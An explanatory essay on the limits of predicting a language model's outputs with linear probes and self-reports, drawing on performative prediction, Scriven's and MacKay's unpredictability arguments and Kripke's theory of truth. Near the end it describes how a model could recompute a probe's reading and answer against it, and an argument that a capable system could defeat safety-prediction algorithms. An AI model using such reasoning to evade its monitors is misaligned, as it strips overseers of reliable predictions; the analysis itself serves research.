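# Limits on reading a language model's beliefs about its own future outputs

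## Probes, self-reports and the ways a prediction can change the output

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers often want to predict a model's output because behavioural tests cover only a small share of the situations that arise in use. They have two tools for this, probes and self-reports. A probe is a small classifier or regression that estimates a property from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. A self-report is a model's description, in words or numbers, of its own state or behaviour. A self-prediction is a model's prediction of a property of its own output.

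Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about a language model can change the output it predicts if it reaches the model or the people who run it. A number that would have been right if it had gone unseen may then be wrong. In some setups no number would be right, and in others several would. Logicians have long studied a similar structure in sentences about their own truth.

### How a language model produces text

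The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) splits "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes every layer as adding something to each vector. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the information in each vector. Here, "activations" means the vectors at each layer and position.

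After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token according to these probabilities (at "temperature zero" it always picks the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Whatever the model has written is therefore part of the input for everything it writes next. Information flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones.

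### How a linear probe works

Suppose someone wants to predict whether a model will answer yes to a yes-or-no question. They collect a few hundred such questions, stop the model at the last token of each one, and store the activation vector from one chosen layer. Then they let the model answer and label each stored vector "yes" or "no" accordingly. The simplest probe takes the average vector of each group and subtracts one from the other:

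$$r = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \theta = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for a new question, measured from the midpoint of the two averages. The dot product $\theta \cdot x$ multiplies $\theta$ and $x$ entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps that sum to the reading $r$, which lies between 0 and 1.

In a toy model with two numbers per vector, if the "yes" average is (1, 0.5) and the "no" average is (−1, −0.5), then θ = (2, 1). A new question with activations (0.5, 0.2) gives a sum of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77.

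*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this recipe with labels for true and false statements instead of yes and no. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) applied a close variant before the model had produced any answer tokens, to predict whether its answer would be correct. About 160 labelled trivia questions were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. The study used the scores only to rank questions. To treat a reading as a probability, a researcher also has to calibrate it, by checking that about 77% of the cases with a reading near 0.77 turn out to be yes, and rescaling the readings if they don't.

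### A reading and a self-report can come apart

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a model's self-reports on the same trials. The researchers gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations over one of them, and asked it which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing among nine sentences. For the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

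So information can be present and easy to extract even when the model's own answers show no trace of it. The probe is not better evidence in every respect, however. It was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model was given none. It also reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights, which has hardly anything that could be called knowledge. A reading shows what someone can decode from the activations, which may be more than the model uses. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which uses a linear probe to read the remaining length of a model's output, avoids the word "plan" because its results do not show that the model uses the estimate. Whether such readings count as beliefs depends on the evidence, and "belief" here means only an internal estimate that could serve as one.

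For self-prediction, a more important difference is that a self-report is part of the model's output, so its tokens join the text the model continues from. A probe reading comes from a calculation outside the model, and whoever runs the probe can withhold it from the model. A reading is hidden if the model never receives it and shown if the model receives it before answering.

### Four ways to influence a yes or a no

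Suppose a model is about to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and someone asks beforehand whether it will say yes. For a one-word answer, they could look at the model's output probabilities. The answer is harder to predict when the model first writes several pages of reasoning. The prediction "the model will answer yes" can affect the answer in four ways.

A prediction can affect the output most directly inside the model, where the model's belief about the answer may help produce that answer. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the directions their probes found had this kind of effect, using beliefs about Spanish vocabulary. They had models label translations as TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the activations over a false statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it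 does a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, a more common way to fit a probe, scored 0.33 with the same training data, although the two kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much the direction it reads contributes to the output.

The trivia experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues contains a possible case that is closer to self-prediction. Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions had the lowest scores on the probe for correctness. The researchers counted "I don't know" as incorrect. If a low internal estimate of success is what leads the model to abstain, the estimate comes true partly through its own effect. (The experiment shows a correlation; it did not intervene on the estimate.)

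Writing down a prediction can also change the output, because the prediction becomes part of the text the model responds to. A model that first writes "I will probably say yes" has that sentence in its context when it answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured a related effect in 22 open models. Each conversation held two yes-or-no questions on one subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer. Changing only that answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

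Inserting a "Yes" to one question did not always make a "Yes" to the next more likely. It did so for every pair of questions in Qwen3-0.6B, but for only 19% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it did so for 12% of pairs when the system prompt cast the model as a survey respondent and 81% when it cast the model as a helpful assistant. These figures don't carry over directly to self-predictions, because the inserted answers were to a different question. When the earlier answer concerns the same question, there is evidence that models tend to keep it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice changed their answers 17.2% of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

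A probe's reading doesn't affect the model's output as long as nobody uses it, but researchers do show models numbers from their own activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) adapted neurofeedback from neuroscience, giving models example sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. In such a task, a model could do well at controlling its activations simply by writing more text of the right sort. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) prevented this by having the model repeat one fixed sentence every turn, with instructions to raise a score that was its only feedback.

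Operators can act on a reading without the model receiving it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), accepting only the 70% of answers that a probe rated highest gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when answers were ranked by surface features alone. If an operator blocks answers based on a reading, the reading may not affect whether the model generates a yes, but it directly affects whether the user receives one, so it matters which of these a prediction is about.

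Training is the slowest way for a prediction to change the output. Developers may train a model on predictions of its behaviour, or on readings of its beliefs, which changes the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models had to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. They learned to predict this difference better, but the fine-tuning also shifted it, by 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B. The Llama model's self-description therefore partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar call this a "fixed-point problem".

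In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained for agreement between self-description and behaviour, and could choose which of the two to change. When they adjusted the descriptions, an outside model using them predicted refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. When they adjusted the behaviour to fit the descriptions, the failure rate on a test with harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. We can't tell from agreement alone whether such training changed the descriptions or the behaviour.

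Probe readings can also feed into training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a probe's estimate of the model's expected reward as the baseline in reinforcement learning. Other people's predictions can affect a model's outputs too, if they are in its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with extra documents about AI systems that behave well, and misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%.

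### The feedback function and consistent values

According to Blandfort and Pawar, one background assumption of a self-prediction experiment is that asking a model does not influence how it behaves. Each of the four routes can make that assumption, or its counterpart for probes, fail. A prediction that changes the chance of the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such predictions as common wherever a machine-learning model makes predictions about people.

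A single feedback function f can describe the influence. Let r be the value of the belief or the shown reading, between 0 and 1, and let f(r) be the chance that the claim comes true when the value is r. A value is consistent, or a fixed point, if f(r) = r, which means the prediction is still correct after it has had its effect. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses the same condition for forecasts in general.

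On a square graph with the prediction r on the horizontal axis and the chance of a yes on the vertical axis, the diagonal shows where the two are equal. If the prediction has no influence, f is a flat line. For a model that will say yes with chance 0.7 whatever anyone predicts, the line sits at height 0.7 and crosses the diagonal once, at r = 0.7. That is the only correct prediction, and it is fixed before anyone makes one. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which brought the term into machine learning, notes that in this case a predictor that is optimal for the conditions it brings about is also the best one available. When predictions influence the outcome, the two can differ.

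Suppose a model's chance of saying yes rises linearly with the probe reading it is shown, from 0.5 at a reading of 0 to 0.9 at a reading of 1, so that f(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r. A probe trained while its readings were hidden from the model gives an accurate reading of 0.7. If the model is then shown that 0.7, its chance of saying yes becomes 0.78, and the reading is too low. The only reading that stays accurate when shown is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Later checks would confirm that reading, but partly because the model was shown it. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares such stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

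Each feedback function f describes one route by which a prediction can affect the output. Hiding a probe's reading from the model makes f flat for that reading, because the reading can no longer change the output. The model's own belief about its output may still affect what it says, and that effect has a separate feedback function. A hidden probe can account for this effect because it is trained on answers that already reflect it.

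If f never meets the diagonal, any number on the display differs from the resulting chance of a yes. The reading is therefore wrong, but the computation involves no paradox. The display still shows a number, because the probe's formula turns any list of activations into one, whatever the claim is about. The model still answers yes or no, and it always has a next token to pick because softmax always yields probabilities that sum to 1.

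## When the model can act against a prediction about itself

A model that always does the opposite of the prediction it receives has the simplest feedback function that never meets the diagonal. It answers no when the display reads "the model will answer yes", and yes when the display reads "the model will answer no". Every yes-or-no prediction that reaches this model is therefore false. Philosophers have argued for decades about people who behave like this, mostly in debates about free will. Their arguments depend on details that also matter for language models, such as who receives the prediction and how much computing each side can do.

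### The diagonal argument

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) sets out the argument with a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious test subject, Bob. When Bob sees a prediction about whether he will do something, he doesn't do it if the predicted probability is 50% or more, and does it if the probability is lower. The machine is still 99% accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

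Three premises together produce a contradiction:

- **Prediction:** some procedure accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some procedure, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can run the two together, so that the rebel receives the predictor's output.

Suppose all three assumptions hold and the predictor outputs "yes" for the combined system. By Rebellion, the system then answers "no", so the prediction is false, which contradicts Prediction. An output of "no" leads to the same contradiction. The argument does not depend on the predictor's data, speed or method, so a more powerful predictor would also fail.

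An operator with a copy of a language model that runs at temperature zero can see this in advance by running it once with "yes" on the display and once with "no". For the contrary model, the first run ends in "no" and the second in "yes". The operator then knows exactly how the model responds to each display, but still can't display a prediction that will be true.

At least one premise must be false, and which one depends on the case. The halting problem in computer science has the same form, and there the premise to reject is Prediction, because no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In the grandfather paradox, people usually reject Rebellion and conclude that a time traveller can't kill their own grandfather.

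It is hard to deny that a model can act against a prediction about itself when it is shown that prediction. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, observed that the motive to defy predictions is simple to program into a computer. He also answered the suspicion that a person would be unable to defy a *correct* prediction. In his example, someone announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one that did.

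Whether language models defy predictions without being told to is a separate, empirical question. In the experiment on advice in the previous section, models kept their first answer more often when they could see it, which suggests that they tend not to.

Co-implementation also holds when the model is shown the reading, because someone only has to put the prediction into the model's input. That leaves Prediction as the false premise. However, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out that the argument rules out accurate prediction only when the prediction affects the outcome being predicted.

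### Why a hidden reading escapes

Now suppose the model is not shown a prediction, but always gives the opposite of the yes-or-no answer it believes it will give. Its belief is always wrong, so a probe that reads the belief and inverts it always predicts the answer correctly. Reporting the model's belief and forecasting its output are therefore different tasks, and no single reading can do both correctly for this model.

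The labels used in training determine which task a probe learns. Suppose a researcher trained the toy probe from the previous section on vectors labelled by what the model believes it will say. Its reading of 0.77 correctly indicates that the model believes it will say yes. If the researcher instead labels the same vectors by what the model went on to answer, the two groups swap labels, θ changes sign, and the reading for the same question is 0.23, which correctly forecasts that the model will say no. The researcher could not tell from the arithmetic that the second probe works by inverting a belief. A researcher who tested the first probe against the model's answers would find it wrong every time and might discard it, even though it reads the belief perfectly.

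Scriven discusses an instrument with a similar "pointer error". The option it indicates is always off by a fixed amount from the one the person goes on to choose. A trial period reveals the error, after which it is "no handicap at all".

A model can contradict its own belief only if some computation comes after the belief. In a transformer, later layers can act against an earlier layer's estimate. At temperature zero, the final scores determine the next token, so nothing can act against them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* similarly acknowledges that Bob can never rebel against his own predictions if he can't help forming an accurate one between his decision and his act.

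The probe succeeds only if the model doesn't receive the inverted reading. Lewis and Richardson report in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that many people first respond to Scriven by suggesting that the predictor make a prediction and then reverse it. This doesn't help if the contrary person learns the final version, however many times the predictor has reversed it.

A model may be able to infer a reading that it is never shown. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to sell him collision cover. The driver can infer the agent's unstated prediction, and may then drive more carefully and prove it wrong. An operator who visibly blocks a model's answers whenever a reading is high could similarly reveal the reading. Scriven advises a predictor with secret data to save it until the gain is very large, because using it sacrifices later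 success.

### When the model contradicts some predictions

A real model would probably contradict predictions only some of the time. Suppose that a shown reading r counts as "yes" if it is at least 1/2 and as "no" otherwise, and that the model contradicts the prediction with probability q. The feedback function is then

$$f(r) = \begin{cases} 1-q & \text{if } r \ge 1/2 \\ q & \text{if } r < 1/2 \end{cases}$$

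At q = 0.2, the model contradicts the displayed prediction 20% of the time. A display of 0.8 counts as "yes", so the model says yes 80% of the time and the display is correct. A display of 0.2 counts as "no", so the model says yes 20% of the time and that display is correct too. Every other number is wrong. For instance, a display of 0.6 leads to a yes 80% of the time. No fact about the model makes 0.8 a better prediction than 0.2, and whoever chooses which one to display determines which one comes true.

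At q = 0.8, displaying 0.8 leads to a yes 20% of the time, and displaying 0.2 leads to a yes 80% of the time. The function can produce only these two chances, and each comes from displaying a number on the other side of 1/2, so there is no consistent value. The smallest error is 0.3, at a display of exactly 0.5, where the chance of a yes is 0.2. More generally, when q is above 1/2, the display is always off by at least q − 1/2.

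A second observer who sees the display but keeps their own forecast hidden does not have this difficulty. When the display shows 0.8, this observer forecasts a yes with probability 0.2 and is well calibrated.

A model that acts against predictions can still have a consistent value. If it says yes 30% of the time when the display reads 70%, and in general f(r) = 1 − r, then a display of 50% is correct. Scriven overlooked this when he answered the objection that his argument applies only to exact predictions, not statistical ones. He replied that someone who is predicted to choose from a certain group of options r% of the time can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead, but this makes the prediction wrong only when r is not 50.

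What removes the consistent value at q = 0.8 is the jump at 1/2. Scriven describes such a jump in his discussion of elections. The economist Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can, in some circumstances, publish a forecast that is still exact after voters have reacted to it. In Scriven's counterexample, some of a candidate's supporters change their vote as soon as the forecast has the candidate winning, so the actual vote jumps when the forecast passes 50%. If enough of them switch, no published forecast is right. (A model that answered at random when the display read exactly 0.5 would restore a consistent value there.)

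These examples, with the two from the previous section, give four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Consistent values | What happens to a shown reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | f(r) = 0.7 | 0.7 | It is as accurate as a hidden one |
| One consistent value | f(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r | about 0.83 | It is accurate at one number, which need not be the accurate hidden reading |
| Several consistent values | q = 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | It is accurate at either number, and helps to bring about the one it shows |
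| No consistent value | q = 0.8 | none | It is wrong, here by at least 0.3 |

A claim's kind depends on its wording and on whether and how the prediction reaches the model. "The model will say yes" is a claim without influence when the probe's reading is hidden from the model, but it can be any of the other three kinds once someone shows the model the reading. In the q example, the claim is a truth-teller at q = 0, where both 0 and 1 are consistent, and a liar at q = 1.

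### Predictions that the agent would be wrong to accept

The brain researcher Donald MacKay thought that an agent could never be right to accept a detailed prediction of its own decision. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who knows the complete state of someone's brain, calculates what the person is about to decide and writes it down. If the note instead describes the person's breathing, reading it may change the breathing, but the scientist can calculate that effect beforehand and write a description that is still correct after the person has read it.

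MacKay denied that the scientist can allow for this effect in the part of the brain that takes in the description. For the adjusted description to be correct, the brain would already have to be in the state that only the arrival of the description can produce. The description may be valid for the scientist who keeps it private, but the person would be wrong to believe it. Because MacKay held that anyone would be right to believe the truth, he concluded that the decision is "logically indeterminate" for the person until they make it. On this view, the person isn't missing a fact that the scientist has.

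Fink objects in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that a prediction may account for its own effects on the agent and so stay true when the agent hears it. He thinks a sufficiently powerful algorithm could solve the resulting equations, though he admits this is a fallible intuition.

The worked examples show that MacKay and Fink are each right about some cases. When f(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r, the accurate hidden reading of 0.7 becomes wrong once the model accepts it, which is the situation MacKay describes. But 0.83 stays accurate when the model accepts it, as Fink expects. At q = 0.8, the model can't correctly accept any number. At q = 0.2, it can correctly accept either 0.2 or 0.8, but a model that accepts 0.2 and rejects 0.8 makes no mistake, so an agent isn't obliged to believe a value just because it is consistent. MacKay's argument is stronger for a description of a whole brain state than for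 a prediction of one word, since a complete description would have to cover the effect of reading every part of it.

### Working out the prediction without seeing it

Scriven argued for something stronger, that a contrary agent can sometimes make itself unpredictable even to a predictor who reveals nothing. The agent does this by working out the prediction for itself. His proof has three conditions:

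- The agent chooses rationally and is able to take each of the options.
- The agent is "contrapredictive", which means that the value of surprising the predictor is greater than the largest difference in value between the options.
- The agent knows what information the predictor has, and can calculate what follows from it before the choice is due.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the agent will say yes. The agent can derive the same prediction, and it then says no. The information implied something false, so it must contain an error. Information without errors therefore implies no prediction of the agent's answer. Scriven thought this was worse for the predictor than having to keep a prediction secret, because "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

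One limit, given by Scriven, is that an agent can falsify one fewer predictor than it has options. If its options are yes and no, it can defy one predictor, but if two predictors disagree, one will be right.

Lewis and Richardson found that the proof tacitly assumes that the predictor can finish its calculation and the agent can finish duplicating it. The proof needs this premise because if the predictor fails only for lack of computing time, we can't conclude anything about what is predictable in principle. But each side's calculation has to take account of the other's. Suppose each side needs at least one more step than the other has available. Then either can finish if its computer is big enough, but they can't both finish.

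Lewis and Richardson say an ambiguity makes the premise easy to miss. For any given agent, some possible predictor can do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some possible agent can. It doesn't follow that a particular agent and predictor can both do enough against each other. Lewis and Richardson also considered an agent that can delay its choice until it finishes calculating. If the predictor could also take as long as it needed, neither would ever stop, and they don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

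Their reply gives a reason to reject Co-implementation when the agent has to calculate the prediction. It doesn't affect the argument about readings shown to the agent, because contradicting a word on a display takes almost no computation.

For language models, the reply favours an observer who has a copy of the model. At temperature zero, the observer can run the copy on the same input and read off the answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs. To defy this prediction without seeing it, the model would have to reproduce its own complete run and still have enough computation left to do the opposite. A linear probe's prediction is easier to defy because calculating it takes a single dot product. The model's later layers receive information from the activations that the probe reads, so the model could in principle compute the same dot product and give an answer that contradicts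 the prediction. A fixed probe would then be wrong even though nobody had shown its reading to the model. Retraining the probe on the new answers would correct the error until the model changed again.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a related argument to AI safety. They assume that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty. They argue that a useful algorithm for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the algorithm on itself. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

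The conclusion seems too strong. If a system can run the algorithm on itself and act on the result, the algorithm may be wrong when the system does so, but it could still be accurate the rest of the time, as the machine is for Bob when he hasn't seen its prediction. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outside observer may be able to predict what the system can't. They defend their first assumption as plausible and say they have no argument for it from first principles.

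### Credences about a choice that is still open

Decision theorists have debated a more general version of that assumption, which also covers agents with no wish to defy anyone. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing can't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, is that the person has no probabilities for the options at all.

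Spohn's main argument uses bets, the traditional way to measure a credence. If you would pay up to 45 for a bet that pays 90 when a claim is true, your credence in the claim is 0.5. Suppose that you slightly prefer B to A, but would do A for a net gain of more than 4. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if you do A, you take it and do A, because you gain 5. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but you decline it because you would gain only 2. Your willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the ratio, so it doesn't reveal a credence. Rabinowicz accepts that such bets can't measure a deliberating agent's credence, because the offer changes what the agent is likely to do, but he doesn't accept that the credence is therefore missing. He thinks credences and bets are less closely connected than Spohn and Levi assume.

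Levi argues that such credences would make principles of rational choice vacuous. Suppose that you prefer A to B and someone offers you a bet on A. You can accept the bet and win it by doing A, so you should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If betting rates measure credences, you are then certain that you will do A. That certainty means B is no longer an option, so a principle that tells you to choose A over B rules nothing out.

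Rabinowicz replies that you can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she isn't sure she will change lanes. Similarly, you may refuse an expensive bet on A if you aren't sure you will do A. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that doing A with the bet is itself one of your options, so you can't have that doubt while you are deliberating. If you consider the bet on its own, you have stopped deliberating and may make predictions. Levi thinks credences about one's options are useless for deliberation, but not incoherent.

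This narrows the dispute to whether the credences have a use, and some uses are plausible. Rabinowicz suggests that they help people spend less time on options they are unlikely to choose. They can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a traveller has to choose between two cities, and Death is waiting in the one he predicted the traveller would choose. As the traveller leans towards one city, Death is more likely to be there, which makes the other city more attractive.

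James Joyce, a decision theorist, treats an agent's beliefs about its own decision as part of deciding. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes passages in which he describes an agent whose confidence in "I decide to do A" rises as A comes to look better. Joyce thinks this isn't wishful thinking because the belief is self-fulfilling, so the more confident the agent is, the more evidence there is that the belief is true. If the belief fully settles the decision, a confidence of 0 and a confidence of 1 are both consistent with what the agent then does, and its preferences determine which of them it reaches.

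Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives a counterexample to the related claim that credences about an act never bear on whether to perform it. If Bob enjoys acting against predictions, including his own, then what he expects to do affects how much he would enjoy each option, and he isn't reasoning badly by taking that into account.

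Liu and Price think that much of the disagreement is about words. Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief, while the tradition that goes back to Frank Ramsey doesn't. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) doesn't either. It treats a decision as a view of one's own future, but one based on reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely. Liu and Price also point out that credences about a current choice can easily come from outside the agent. They imagine an agent who may have no credence about the choice but carries a digital assistant that estimates the probabilities of the agent's actions from past behaviour.

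A hidden probe is in the assistant's position. Even if Levi and Spohn are right about deliberating agents, their thesis limits only what the model can predict while it is still deciding, not what the probe can read.

The debate raises a different difficulty for self-reports. It seems odd that an agent should know less about its own coming choice than an observer does, but Liu and Price (2018) explain this by what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your beliefs. Similarly, a model asked whether it will call chess a sport may simply consider whether chess is a sport. Its self-prediction is then a first attempt at the answer, and it is accurate only if the model reaches the same answer again with the first attempt in its context.

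## Claims settled by facts and claims that depend on themselves

A prediction can have exactly one consistent value for two different reasons. Facts may settle the value before anyone predicts anything, or the prediction may affect the outcome so that only one value would be correct if predicted. Counting consistent values doesn't distinguish these cases. In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke found a way to distinguish them for sentences about truth. He assigned truth values in stages and looked at which sentences ever received one.

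The two standard problem cases are the liar and the truth-teller. The liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If we assume it is true, it follows that it is not true, and if we assume it is not true, it follows that it is. The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". We can assume it is true or false without contradiction, but nothing settles which it is.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, warned that a sentence's wording may not reveal that it is paradoxical. He repeats a story in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and thought Moore's "no" was the only false thing Moore ever said. If everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was a liar sentence, but if he had said even one other false thing, it was an ordinary truth. As the previous section showed, the wording of "The model will say yes" also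 can't be relied on to show whether the sentence is paradoxical.

### Kripke's construction

The standard solution at the time came from the logician Alfred Tarski. It divides language into levels and lets a sentence be about the truth of lower-level sentences only, so nobody can form the liar sentence. Kripke's counterexample supposes that John Dean says everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each statement is about the other, so each would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet if Dean has said one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true. The facts settle both statements, but nobody could have worked out the order from the wording.

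Kripke instead uses a single word "true" and leaves it undefined for some sentences. At each stage there is a list E of sentences to which "true" applies and a list F of sentences to which it doesn't. A sentence on neither list has no value so far. To evaluate longer sentences with such gaps, he uses the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene:

- "Not p" is true if p is false, and false if p is true.
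- "p or q" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false.
- "p and q" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one is false.
- "Everything is so" works like a long "and", and "something is so" like a long "or".

In all other cases the sentence has no truth value. "Snow is white or the liar is true" is true because its first part is true. Kripke insists that "undefined" marks the absence of a truth value, not a third value alongside true and false.

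The construction starts with both lists empty and repeats one operation, the jump J:

$$(E_0, F_0) = (\varnothing, \varnothing), \qquad (E_{n+1}, F_{n+1}) = J(E_n, F_n)$$

The jump uses the current lists to interpret "true", works out which sentences are then true and which are false, and puts them on the new lists. "Snow is white" doesn't contain the word "true", so it can be evaluated at stage 0, where it comes out true. At stage 1 it is on the list E, so "'Snow is white' is true" comes out true. If a newspaper printed "Snow is white", then "Some sentence in that newspaper is true" also comes out true at stage 1, and the claim that this last sentence is true comes out true at stage 2.

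The jump never retracts a value, because the rules assign values based only on existing values, never on gaps, so filling a gap can't undo anything. The first jump can only add sentences, since it starts from empty lists. If one jump only adds, the next starts from longer lists that agree with the old ones, so it only adds too. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A rule that treated sentences without a value as "not true" would break it. The liar has no value at the start, so "the liar is not true" would come out true at stage 0. But that sentence is the liar, so at stage 1 it would be on the list E and come out false.

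Some sentences need infinitely many stages. The series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on never ends, so the claim that all its sentences are true has no value at any finite stage. Kripke therefore pools the values from all the finite stages and jumps again. The process must end, because each stage that adds something gives values to new sentences, and eventually none are left to add. At that point J(E, F) = (E, F), which is again a fixed point, but this time it is a whole assignment of values instead of a single number. In it, any sentence p and the sentence "p is true" have the same status. The fixed point reached from empty lists is the least one, meaning that every other fixed point contains all of its values.

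### Grounded, ungrounded and paradoxical sentences

A sentence is grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point, and its level is the first stage at which it gets one. All other sentences are ungrounded. The truth-teller and the liar are both ungrounded because each could get a value only from its own value at an earlier stage, and each starts with none.

The truth-teller and the liar behave differently when the construction starts from other lists. If we put the truth-teller on the list E at the start, it comes out true at the next stage and stays true, and the construction reaches another fixed point. If we put it on the list F, it stays false. The liar comes out false if we put it on E and true if we put it on F, so it has no truth value at any fixed point. Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical.

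Some ungrounded sentences can take only one truth value. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, discusses the "tautology-teller", "This sentence is either true or not true". Under the Kleene rules it has a value only if it already has one, so it has no value in the least fixed point. It is true in some other fixed points and false in none. Walsh calls a sentence inevitable if it has one truth value in some fixed point and the opposite value in none. The tautology-teller is therefore inevitable, and so is every grounded sentence.

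"The truth-teller is true or it is not true" is also inevitable, but it is true only in fixed points that arbitrarily assign the truth-teller a value. Kripke excludes such choices with a stricter notion. A fixed point is intrinsic if none of its values conflicts with a value in any other fixed point, and a sentence is intrinsic if it has a value in such a fixed point. The tautology-teller is intrinsic, but "The truth-teller is true or it is not true" isn't. The largest intrinsic fixed point contains every value that doesn't require an arbitrary choice. Fitting notes that the truth-teller has no value there either.

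### The same stages for a yes-or-no model

Suppose a model answers several yes-or-no questions, and each claim about the answers has its own display. A display stays blank until its claim becomes true or false, then shows "yes" for true or "no" for false. If a question tells the model to respond to a display, the model waits while that display is blank.

| Claim | How the model answers | First value | Readings that stay correct if someone sets the display by hand |
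|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt claim: "The model will say yes" | It says yes because the prompt tells it to | True at stage 0 | "Yes" |
| Reading claim: "The display for the prompt claim will read yes" | No further answer involved | True at stage 1 | "Yes" |
| Truth-teller: "The model will say yes" | It repeats what this claim's display reads | None | "Yes" or "no" |
| Tautology-teller: "The model will say yes" | It says yes as soon as this claim's display reads anything | None | "Yes" |
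| Liar: "The model will say yes" | It says the opposite of what this claim's display reads | None | None |

At stage 0 all the displays are blank. The model can answer the question behind the prompt claim without a display, so it answers yes and the claim is true. At stage 1 that claim's display reads "yes", which makes the reading claim true. At stage 2 the display for the reading claim also reads "yes", and nothing changes after that. In the truth-teller case, the model can't answer until the display is filled in, but the display stays blank until the model answers. The displays for the tautology-teller and the liar stay blank for the same reason.

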